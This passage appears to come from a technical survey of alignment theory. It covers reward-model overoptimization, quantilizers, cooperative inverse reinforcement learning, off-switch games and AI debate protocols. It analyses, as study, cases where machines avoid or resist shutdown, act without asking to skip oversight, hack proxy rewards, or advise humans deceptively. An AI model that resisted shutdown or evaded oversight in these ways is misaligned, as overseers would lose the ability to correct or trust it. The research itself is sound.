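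Their example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. A system that maximizes only revenue plus engagement first raises the total to 20, when all four equal 5. It continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 and the other two are 0, and the total falls to 14.1, below its starting value.

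The loss is limited here because no attribute falls below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found the conditions under which the loss can be made arbitrarily large. Roughly, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. These conditions typically hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the last.

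They proved that two remedies work in the model. The agent can leave unmentioned attributes unchanged, or the person can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. In the example, the person would have to update the proxy before the total passes 20. The second remedy also needs an agent that wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and doesn't interfere with them. The person must also always update correctly.

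A proxy reward can include everything that matters and still fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* shows that even a small reward for a means to a goal can cause severe misalignment. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 100, after which the agent has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so the best policy averages about 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 0.2 per step for standing at the last stop before the goal, the agent will stand there forever. The proxy's error is at most 0.2 per step, so the 2ε guarantee for imperfect estimates still holds, but it is vacuous because it allows a loss of 0.4 per step, which is more than the best policy's average reward.

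In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a lower bound on how much a designer must specify to be safe when an agent's reward depends only on outcomes. If each outcome is within a capable agent's reach with probability at most p, the proxy reward must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. D measures the gap between the lowest acceptable performance and the performance an agent would achieve by optimizing an unrelated reward. If these are 0.5 and 0.01 on the paper's scale, D is about 2.3 bits. The bound is then only about 290 kilobytes when p is one in a million, but 290 gigabytes when p is one in a trillion.

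The bound is therefore prohibitive only when p or the performance from an unrelated reward is extremely small. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is realistic when an outcome is a long history of events. Their theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another. They extend it to clusters of outcomes with equal value, but not to the gradual similarity that lets real reward models generalize. They prove that a proxy with very little information can still improve on uninformed behaviour if designers limit how hard the agent optimizes it.

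### Average error and coverage

Designers usually test a reward model on answers from the reference policy. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out what such a test can guarantee, using two quantities. The first, ε², is the reward model's average squared error on those answers. The second, the coverage coefficient C, compares the reference policy with some better policy. For each answer, divide the better policy's probability of giving it by the reference policy's; C is the average of this ratio over the better policy's answers. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, and the reference policy gives it once in 100 times, C is 100. A large C means that the reference policy rarely gives the good answers.

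The average error on any policy's answers is at most √(C · ε²), where C is that policy's coefficient and ε² is the average squared error. In the earlier example, one of a million options is overrated by 1,000, so the average squared error is 1. The optimizer's coefficient is a million, so the bound is 1,000, which equals the error at the option it picks.

Huang and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this dependence. For any way of choosing answers and any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there are cases where the method does worse, by at least ¼√(C · ε²), than a policy with coverage at most C. If C is 10,000, the shortfall can be at least 0.25 even when the reward model's typical error ε is only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Low average error therefore ensures low regret only relative to policies that the reference policy covers well.

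A common method, best-of-N, draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. It makes no answer more than N times as likely as the reference policy does, so its average error is at most √(N · ε²). With a typical error ε of 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for 100 answers and 1 for 10,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. A larger N makes the sample more likely to include a good answer, but also a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues proved that regret can grow in this way, and that even the best choice of N may leave more regret than necessary.

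Their alternative weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and gives no weight to answers below it. This limits how much more likely any answer can become, however many samples are drawn. With the right setting, the method's regret is within a constant factor of the lower bound, and more computation does not worsen the guarantee. The right setting depends on C and ε, which designers may not know.

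### Two bounds that use a trusted policy

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits optimization more directly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, gives the example of an agent that maximizes stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a policy people trust, such as a distribution over plans human traders might make. It ranks the plans by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the trusted policy's probabilities.

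A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted policy, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100, so if the trusted policy causes a disaster once in a million plans, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound holds for any errors in the proxy, however heavy their tails, and even if every disaster is in the top 1% of plans ranked by the proxy.

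Picking from the top 1% is still somewhat useful. In the first example, where values and errors are normally distributed, it gives an average true value of 1.9, compared with 2.3 for picking the best of 1,000.

The bound is useful only if the trusted policy rarely causes harm. If that policy causes harm in 2% of cases, the bound on the probability of harm at q = 0.01 is 2, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. If the quantilizer selects each of ten successive actions separately, a sequence can become 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely as under the trusted policy. Selecting whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but plans that the trusted policy would almost never produce, including good ones, remain very unlikely.

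Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different fact about the trusted policy. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation r > 0 over the states and actions it visits. For example, average speed is correlated with short commutes in ordinary traffic. They measure departures from the trusted policy by the chi-squared divergence χ², the average squared amount by which the ratio of new to old probabilities differs from 1. If both gains are in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then

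true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

This is because the proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, the new policy shifts probability entirely towards states where the remainder is high, and the square root is the most the proxy can gain from this shift.

In the first example, the correlation r is 0.71. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.80, so the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.13. The actual gain is 0.56. With q = 0.01, χ² is 99, and the bound guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than about 6 standard deviations, although it rises by 1.9. At that q, r would have to be above 0.96 to guarantee any improvement. The bound is therefore useful for mild optimization or very good proxies. Either use requires estimating r from judgments of true reward, and those judgments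 may be wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states an agent reaches as well as its actions, since one unusual action can lead to a very different future. This gave higher true reward than penalizing changes in actions alone, both in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control and in training a language model.

### When the trusted policy is only predicted

Nobody can write down the probability that a trusted person would take each possible action, so in practice developers use a model trained to imitate people instead. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Michael Cohen and colleagues, shows that this substitution can undo the guarantee.

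Suppose a person would take some harmful action with probability 10^−12. A Bayesian imitator that has no data on the person in quite this situation may assign the action a probability of 0.001. This is still an excellent prediction, because the misplaced 0.1% reduces the imitator's accuracy by only about 0.001 nats. But a policy that always takes the harmful action has a divergence of 27.6 nats from the person and only 6.9 from the imitator, so a limit of 10 nats would exclude the policy if measured from the person and allow it if measured from the imitator. Replacing the person with the imitator also weakens a quantilizer's bound on the probability of harm, which rises from 10^−10 to 10% when q = 0.01.

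Collecting more ordinary demonstrations may not solve this, because an optimizer can search for situations where the imitator's predictions are still uncertain. Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the person. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the person is on the list, the imitator never overestimates an action's probability, so a penalty based on the imitator is at least as strong as one based on the person. They prove that this approach works if the list is sufficiently inclusive.

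The guarantee survives, but it has drawbacks. When two plausible models recommend different actions, every action can end up with a low probability, and then no useful policy stays close to the imitator. The agent may also keep needing human help. The argument relies on realizability, as does the guardrail that uses the most cautious plausible theory.

### Measurements of over-optimization

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the first systematic curves of reward model overoptimization in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimized against the proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. Under this formula, the gain returns to zero at four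 times the KL divergence at which it peaks.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)*, a survey, finds that the pattern persists across training methods and model sizes, and reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows it, with diminishing returns. In their 2025 experiments on grade-school math problems, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while their alternative did not show this decline. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics (2026)* describes a more mundane error, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

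In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the peak depends on the amount of feedback. A gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then picked the best of N answers by proxy score, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any N.

Their theory treats true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the expected gain is at most

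σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. More feedback therefore has steeply diminishing returns, and a divergence much above log(pM) adds risk without raising the limit.

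The measured peaks closely fitted a curve in √(log M), even when random noise had reversed a third of the preferences. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted about as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

The theory also helps explain why the curves turn down. If the proxy were the correct average of the true reward given the data, optimizing it harder could never lower the expected true reward. Someone who knew that errors were heavy-tailed would correct for this by trusting an enormous score less than a moderate one. Trained reward models do not reliably make such corrections. The gold model also defines the true reward in these experiments, so the curves leave out errors people make when judging answers.

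## A human who always chooses correctly

Designers who cannot write down a correct reward function can instead have the machine learn what a person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a person's actions, which reward function would make those actions optimal. The inference goes wrong if the person makes mistakes.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as the human acts. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

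To choose correctly in this game, the human has to know how the robot will interpret her choices. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. If she does that, a robot that expects her to choose as if she were alone would infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

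Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent. They admit that the reduction rests on an infeasible assumption, that someone can program both players. Nayebi (2026) adds in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that the framework implicitly assumes a common prior.

### The off-switch game

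The same researchers then asked whether such a machine would let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a machine has a plan worth U to the human but does not know U. It can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing the plan and letting the human either permit it or switch the machine off.

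Suppose the human permits the plan exactly when U is positive. Deferring is then worth max(U, 0), which is never less than U or 0. This is true for every value of U, so it is also true on average, and deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves with probability 60%, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant still asks but gains very little by doing so.

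### How often the human may be wrong

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, whatever the value of U. Let G be E[max(U, 0)], the expected benefit from good plans, and let L be −E[min(U, 0)], the expected harm from bad ones. Acting at once is worth G − L. Deferring is worth (1 − q)G − qL, because a human who errs blocks good plans and permits bad ones. If the machine expects the plan to do more good than harm, it therefore defers only when

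q < L / (G + L)

The table gives this limit for a machine whose belief about U is normal with standard deviation 1.

| Mean of U | Chance that the plan is harmful | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.013% |

The value of deferring falls in proportion to q, so this part of the guarantee weakens gradually. But the machine stops deferring abruptly, at an error rate that depends on its confidence. The assistant defers to Alice as long as she errs less than 31% of the time in the first hotel example, and less than 1.2% of the time in the second.

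A limit of this kind is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But as a machine learns more about a person, it becomes more confident and defers to that person less. Designers could keep the machine artificially uncertain, but that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

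Their own model of human error is milder than a constant q. The human permits a plan worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

With β = 0.5, she errs 45% of the time when the stakes are 0.1, 12% when they are 1, and 0.25% when they are 3. For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring over the best alternative is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the human's answer responds strongly to U. The second is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random.

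When μ is positive, this gain is positive as long as β is below σ²/(2μ). At that limit, the human's error rate equals the probability the machine assigns to the plan being harmful, so the middle column of the table also gives the error rate below which the gain is positive. For a mean of 1, this rate is 16% instead of 7%, because most of her errors concern plans that matter little. The rate still falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident.

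*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also considers other forms of irrationality. A machine that is completely certain of U gains nothing by asking a human who always chooses correctly, and loses by asking one who sometimes errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

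### Repeated and costly questions

The game also assumes that the machine asks only once and that asking carries no penalty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, relaxes both assumptions. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human rejects the first plan by ordering a shutdown, the machine does better to stay on and propose something else. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", removes this problem, because a rational human would then order a shutdown only if no available plan was worth trying.

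The assumption that interruptions do no harm is harder to remove. With a perfect human, asking gains L, which in the table's example is 0.08 when the mean is 1 and 0.0004 when the mean is 3. In the second case, the machine is confident enough that it will not ask if the interruption loses even a thousandth of a unit. According to the post, most people would not want an assistant that asks before touching every cushion, and failures of deference may be mild, since the disobedient machines in its examples typically pause or try something else and rarely carry out the plan that the human rejected.

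Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another weakness. If the machine can learn about U from some other source, it may disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Smitha Milli and colleagues found that a machine that acts on an imperfect human's inferred preferences can do better for her than one that follows her orders. This is true only if its inferences are good.

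### A machine with the wrong model

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a machine whose model of the reward contains a mistake. The machine can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the machine maximizes 2 + 52θ. That machine calculates a reward of at least 2 for the risky option and takes it whatever the human says. If θ is 1, the human loses 50. The reversed sign and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. The remaining 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so no strategy for the human gives a positive expected reward.

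Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty machine is uncertain about θ but certain of the sign, so it expects to lose by obeying the switch. If the designers force it to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe option and then shut the machine down, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a machine that knows about the override may avoid the places where the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working machine shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the machine would otherwise have earned removes its reason to resist, but it will still avoid the switch if that brings any benefit.

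Carey's worked cases all use a reversed sign, and he notes that a wrong prior causes the same problems. Suppose a machine believes that U has mean 3 when the mean is really −3, and the human errs in 0.1% of decisions. That rate is above the limit of 0.013%, so the machine acts at once and loses 3 on average. Deferring would have lost about 0.003. The graceful failure described in the forum post therefore requires the machine's beliefs to be roughly correct. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the prior or the reward function is wrong.

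Neth objects that even a machine with a correct prior may refuse to defer. The argument for deferring resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to worst cases sometimes prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic machine should allow for mistakes in its own updating. Neth points out that any chance of such a mistake makes it rational to refuse information in some situation.

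That result shows that such a situation exists but gives little information about how common it is. In the first hotel example, suppose the assistant has some chance of drawing the opposite conclusion from Alice's answer. This has the same effect as an error by Alice, so asking is still worthwhile as long as the chance is below 31%.

Neth's other objection is that the machine may mishear the human. In the second hotel example, suppose the assistant mistakes "yes" for "no", or "no" for "yes", 2% of the time. When it hears "no", there is an 84% chance that Alice said no. Booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, because she would lose only 5 if she dislikes the hotel and gain 45 if she likes it. The assistant loses nothing by listening, but it expects to do better by booking even when it hears "no".

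### Preferences that behaviour does not reveal

A machine can calculate these limits only if it knows how the human errs. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that it cannot learn this from behaviour alone. They split an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. At least three such explanations fit any behaviour.

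- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does.
- The person always picks the worst option by her own standards, and values the opposite.
- The person acts by a fixed rule that has nothing to do with what she values.

All three predict the same actions in every situation, so no experiment can distinguish between them, and a Bayesian learner's relative weights on them never change from the prior. This happens even when the prior includes the true explanation. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives a mild example, in which a machine is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the machine concludes that she has a bias against admitting her plain tastes.

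Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity is not enough to identify the true explanation. The first explanation can be described by a program that reproduces the behaviour, plus a few extra lines. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because it also has to reproduce the behaviour. A realistic account of a person's values and biases is probably longer, because it contains more information than her behaviour does. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits. If it adds five, a prior that halves with each bit gives the reversed explanation 1/32 of the original's weight, however much the machine observes. In the off-switch game, this has the same effect as an error rate of about 3%, which is already too high for a machine whose belief has a mean of 2.

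Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the machine needs assumptions about people that do not come from their behaviour. Fairly weak assumptions are enough in simple cases. If a person choosing between two options errs less than half the time, and her errors are independent, the option she chooses more often will eventually be the one she prefers. This fails when her mistakes are systematic, such as when she always underestimates how long a task will take.

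Another reply is that workable assumptions must exist because people infer each other's preferences every day, though this does not show that a machine would find them without help. A more practical reply is that a rough model of human error may be good enough. In the 2016 experiments on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a simulated human taught a robot to navigate a grid, and regret was lowest when the robot modelled her as moderately reliable. A robot that modelled her behaviour as random learned nothing, and one that modelled it as perfect could not distinguish reward functions with the same best path. But the simulated human was a skilled teacher, so the experiments did not test the effect of systematic bias.

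### When the machine knows more than the human

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that has code for deleting some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

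| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to permit the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. This is the best they can do without communicating, so the AI avoids oversight of the older code even though it shares the human's goals and she makes no mistakes. If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could permit the code only when it matched the version, for an average of 2.

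Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. When the human knows only some of it, they found games in which giving the human more information, or giving the AI less, makes the AI defer less often. Allowing limited communication can have the same effect.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) looks for a guarantee that does not depend on the human being right. An already trained policy proposes an action at each step. The AI decides whether to ask or act alone, and the human simultaneously decides whether to oversee or trust. She can change or stop the action only if the AI asks and she oversees. Under certain conditions on the two players' rewards, if the AI benefits from acting alone in some state instead of asking, that choice cannot leave the human worse off.

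An approximate version requires only that the human's value and the AI's value differ by at most δ under every pair of policies. Suppose the AI gains g by acting alone. The human's value was at most the AI's old value plus δ and is now at least the AI's new value minus δ, so it changes by at least g − 2δ. The human therefore gains if g > 2δ, and loses at most 2δ if g ≥ 0. The 2ε guarantee for an agent with imperfect estimates uses the same arithmetic.

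The guarantee still holds, with a stated bound, but δ covers the whole future. Overman and Bayati also consider players who share a reward at each step, apart from a private part of at most κ. The human then loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1, no policy is worth more than 100. The bound is then 4 if κ is 0.01, but if κ is 0.25 it is 100, which rules nothing out. As with ε, tests on ordinary behaviour cannot establish that δ or κ is small.

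In a grid-world experiment, the AI and a simulated human learned to cooperate so well that the AI stopped entering lava, even though the human could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. In a second experiment, language models played both the AI and the human on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, so neither experiment measured how real people make mistakes.

### Advisers with their own aims

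Rationality protects the human differently when she acts on the machine's advice than when she supervises its actions, as she has so far. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a human who must guess a string of bits and an AI that sees the bits but whose goal is for her to guess as many ones as possible. The AI commits in advance to a rule for what it will tell her. She knows this rule and updates exactly by Bayes' rule.

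Suppose a bit is 1 with probability 0.3. Without advice, the human guesses 0 and is right 70% of the time. The AI's best rule is to say "1" whenever the bit is 1, and also in three out of seven cases when it is 0. After hearing "1", she considers both values equally likely, so she may as well guess 1. She now guesses 1 in 60% of cases but is still right 70% of the time, so only the AI benefits from the advice.

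Yachbes and Tardos proved that she gains nothing whenever the bits are independent. If they are correlated, her expected number of correct guesses can rise, but to no more than 3/2 of what it was without advice. In their best example, with six bits, it rises from 3.1 to 3.9. Her rationality guarantees that she is no worse off than without advice, since she could ignore it. A credulous human can end up worse off. If the AI always says "1" and she believes it, she is right only 30% of the time.

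Competition between advisers can do more, even when the human is not perfectly rational. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that some weighted combination of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's. For example, several medical AIs might each aim for good treatment but also favour one company's drugs. If every drug has an AI that favours it, averaging the AIs' goals cancels the biases and leaves the doctor's goal.

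Their first theorem concerns a perfectly rational user. If an adviser with exactly her goals could lead her to the best action, she does equally well in any equilibrium among the competing AIs. A second theorem concerns a user who honestly reports her estimates and then chooses an action at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with expected utility. She still gets nearly the utility that a perfectly aligned adviser would give her.

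The noise itself reduces the user's expected utility only slightly. If she chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(u/β), where u is the action's expected utility, she loses at most β log k when choosing among k actions. With ten actions and β = 0.05, that is about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The noisy user's guarantee is stronger in one respect, because the ideal adviser needs to teach her only the approximate value of each action. A tiny change in her estimates changes her probabilities only slightly, but it could flip a perfectly rational user's choice. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that a rational user might deliberately commit to choosing noisily in this way.

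In a third version, the user tests each AI and relies on the best one, which gives a similar guarantee without assumptions about how information is distributed. All three results still assume that the AIs commit to fixed rules for conversation and reach an equilibrium. They also depend on the AIs having different faults. In tests on ethical judgments and film ratings, a weighted combination of up to 100 simulated AIs matched the target much better than any single AI. But if every medical AI undervalues the same side effect, no weighted average will correct it. AI debate, in which systems argue before a human judge, also relies on competition, but there the judge has to decide who is right.

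## A judge modelled as an oracle, in AI debate

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not have answered it alone picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train systems on tasks too complex for people to check. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so systems trained to win would learn to be honest. The theory treats the judge as a human-judgment oracle, which correctly answers any question that is simple enough. Later work has removed other idealizations from the 2018 proof but mostly kept this one.

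### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, a judge with polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex on a large board.

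A computation may take 2^100 steps and still use little enough memory that the judge can read its contents at any one moment. Suppose Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes". She writes down what the memory contains at the halfway point, which splits her claim into two smaller ones, that the first half of the computation leads to that state and that the second half leads from there to "yes". If her original claim is false, at least one of these is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice splits it in the same way. After 100 rounds the disputed claim covers a single step, which the judge checks. If Alice has told the truth throughout, Bob has no false claim to pick.

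Debate of this kind can decide only problems in PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could work through all possible debates one at a time and find out which side wins if both play optimally.

The judge also has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the question's length. If a circuit with s logic gates computes the answer, log s + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 for a million gates.

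A step in the computation can also be a question for a person, such as whether a paragraph is misleading. The proof still works because it uses only the answer, not how the person reached it. Complexity theorists say such a proof relativizes. Other methods let a single untrusted prover convince a judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but they rewrite the computation as polynomials, much as the GKR protocol does, and nobody can write human judgment as a polynomial. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives this obstacle as the reason researchers turned to two debaters.

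### Flaws that neither debater can find

The 2018 proof works only if Bob can always tell which half of Alice's claim is false. In 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a realistic Bob may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake.

Suppose x is the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes, as in RSA signatures, and Alice claims that x is prime. She and her opponent, Bob, can both run a fast test that shows she is wrong. But they are debating her argument, in which she splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor of x. To know which claim is false, Bob would have to factor x, and there is no known fast way to do that. If he guesses a range in every round, he has about a 2^−1024 chance of reaching the factor. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) report in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator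 Debate* that such arguments also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave a first solution in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Alice has to write out her whole argument, with every step simple enough for a person to judge. Bob looks for a wrong step, and the judge checks only that one. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having more. Alice can no longer use her argument about x, because she would have to list about 2^1024 possible factors.

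This works for problems where someone can write out a complete, checkable argument in a feasible number of steps, some of which may be questions put to a person. For example, a contract is sound if every passage is sound, so Bob can point to the worst passage and the judge doesn't have to read the rest. The drawback is that Alice can't leave anything out. If she has made a large change to a program, she must document how and why every piece of it works before Bob raises any objection.

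### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to avoid the need to write everything out. Alice again breaks her claim into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the false one.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into q sub-claims, using an agreed rule for combining their answers.
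3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim.
5. After d levels, the judge answers the last question.

In each round, Alice earns a reward proportional to the gap between Bob's earlier probability and the one his new estimates imply if she named the direction of the gap correctly, and loses that amount if she didn't. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new estimates. The rewards grow by a constant factor ρ each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob only in a late round still makes up for her earlier losses. At the start, she also receives a small reward if her answer matches one drawn at random from Bob's first estimate.

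Now suppose that one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice can only pick one at random, and it will probably be true, so Bob's estimate will be off by 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. She therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

Honest arguments can fail for a similar reason. If a conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims, all of them true, Bob can give each a 99% probability while asserting that exactly one is false. Each estimate is almost right, but together they imply that the conclusion is certainly wrong. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors coincide.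 In this example, ρ is 100. Alice gains nothing by using unstable arguments dishonestly, but she will lose if she is honest and can find only unstable ones.

The guarantee depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. Suppose Alice could answer every sub-claim in her argument on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and the argument is stable on all but the same fraction. If training also brings both players within ε/ρ^(d+1) of their best payoffs, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ρ = 4, three levels (d = 3) and ε = 1%, she answers more than 95% correctly, but each tolerance is only about 0.00004.

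The guarantee weakens gradually as training becomes less accurate, but it still needs very accurate training. It also holds only on average over questions, so it does not establish that any particular answer is right. Bob's strategy is a reply to Alice's, so he needs retraining whenever hers changes. The bound on his size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about a billion for 10 sub-claims and 2^297 for 99. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find him.

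Brown-Cohen and colleagues also report that the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired it.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an AI, Alice, that has written a social science paper. Alice claims that one of her statistical assumptions is justified, and everyone agrees that it is justified if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it.

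Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that two thirds of them, 66, support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones those are, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, just over 1/4, of finding one she is wrong about.

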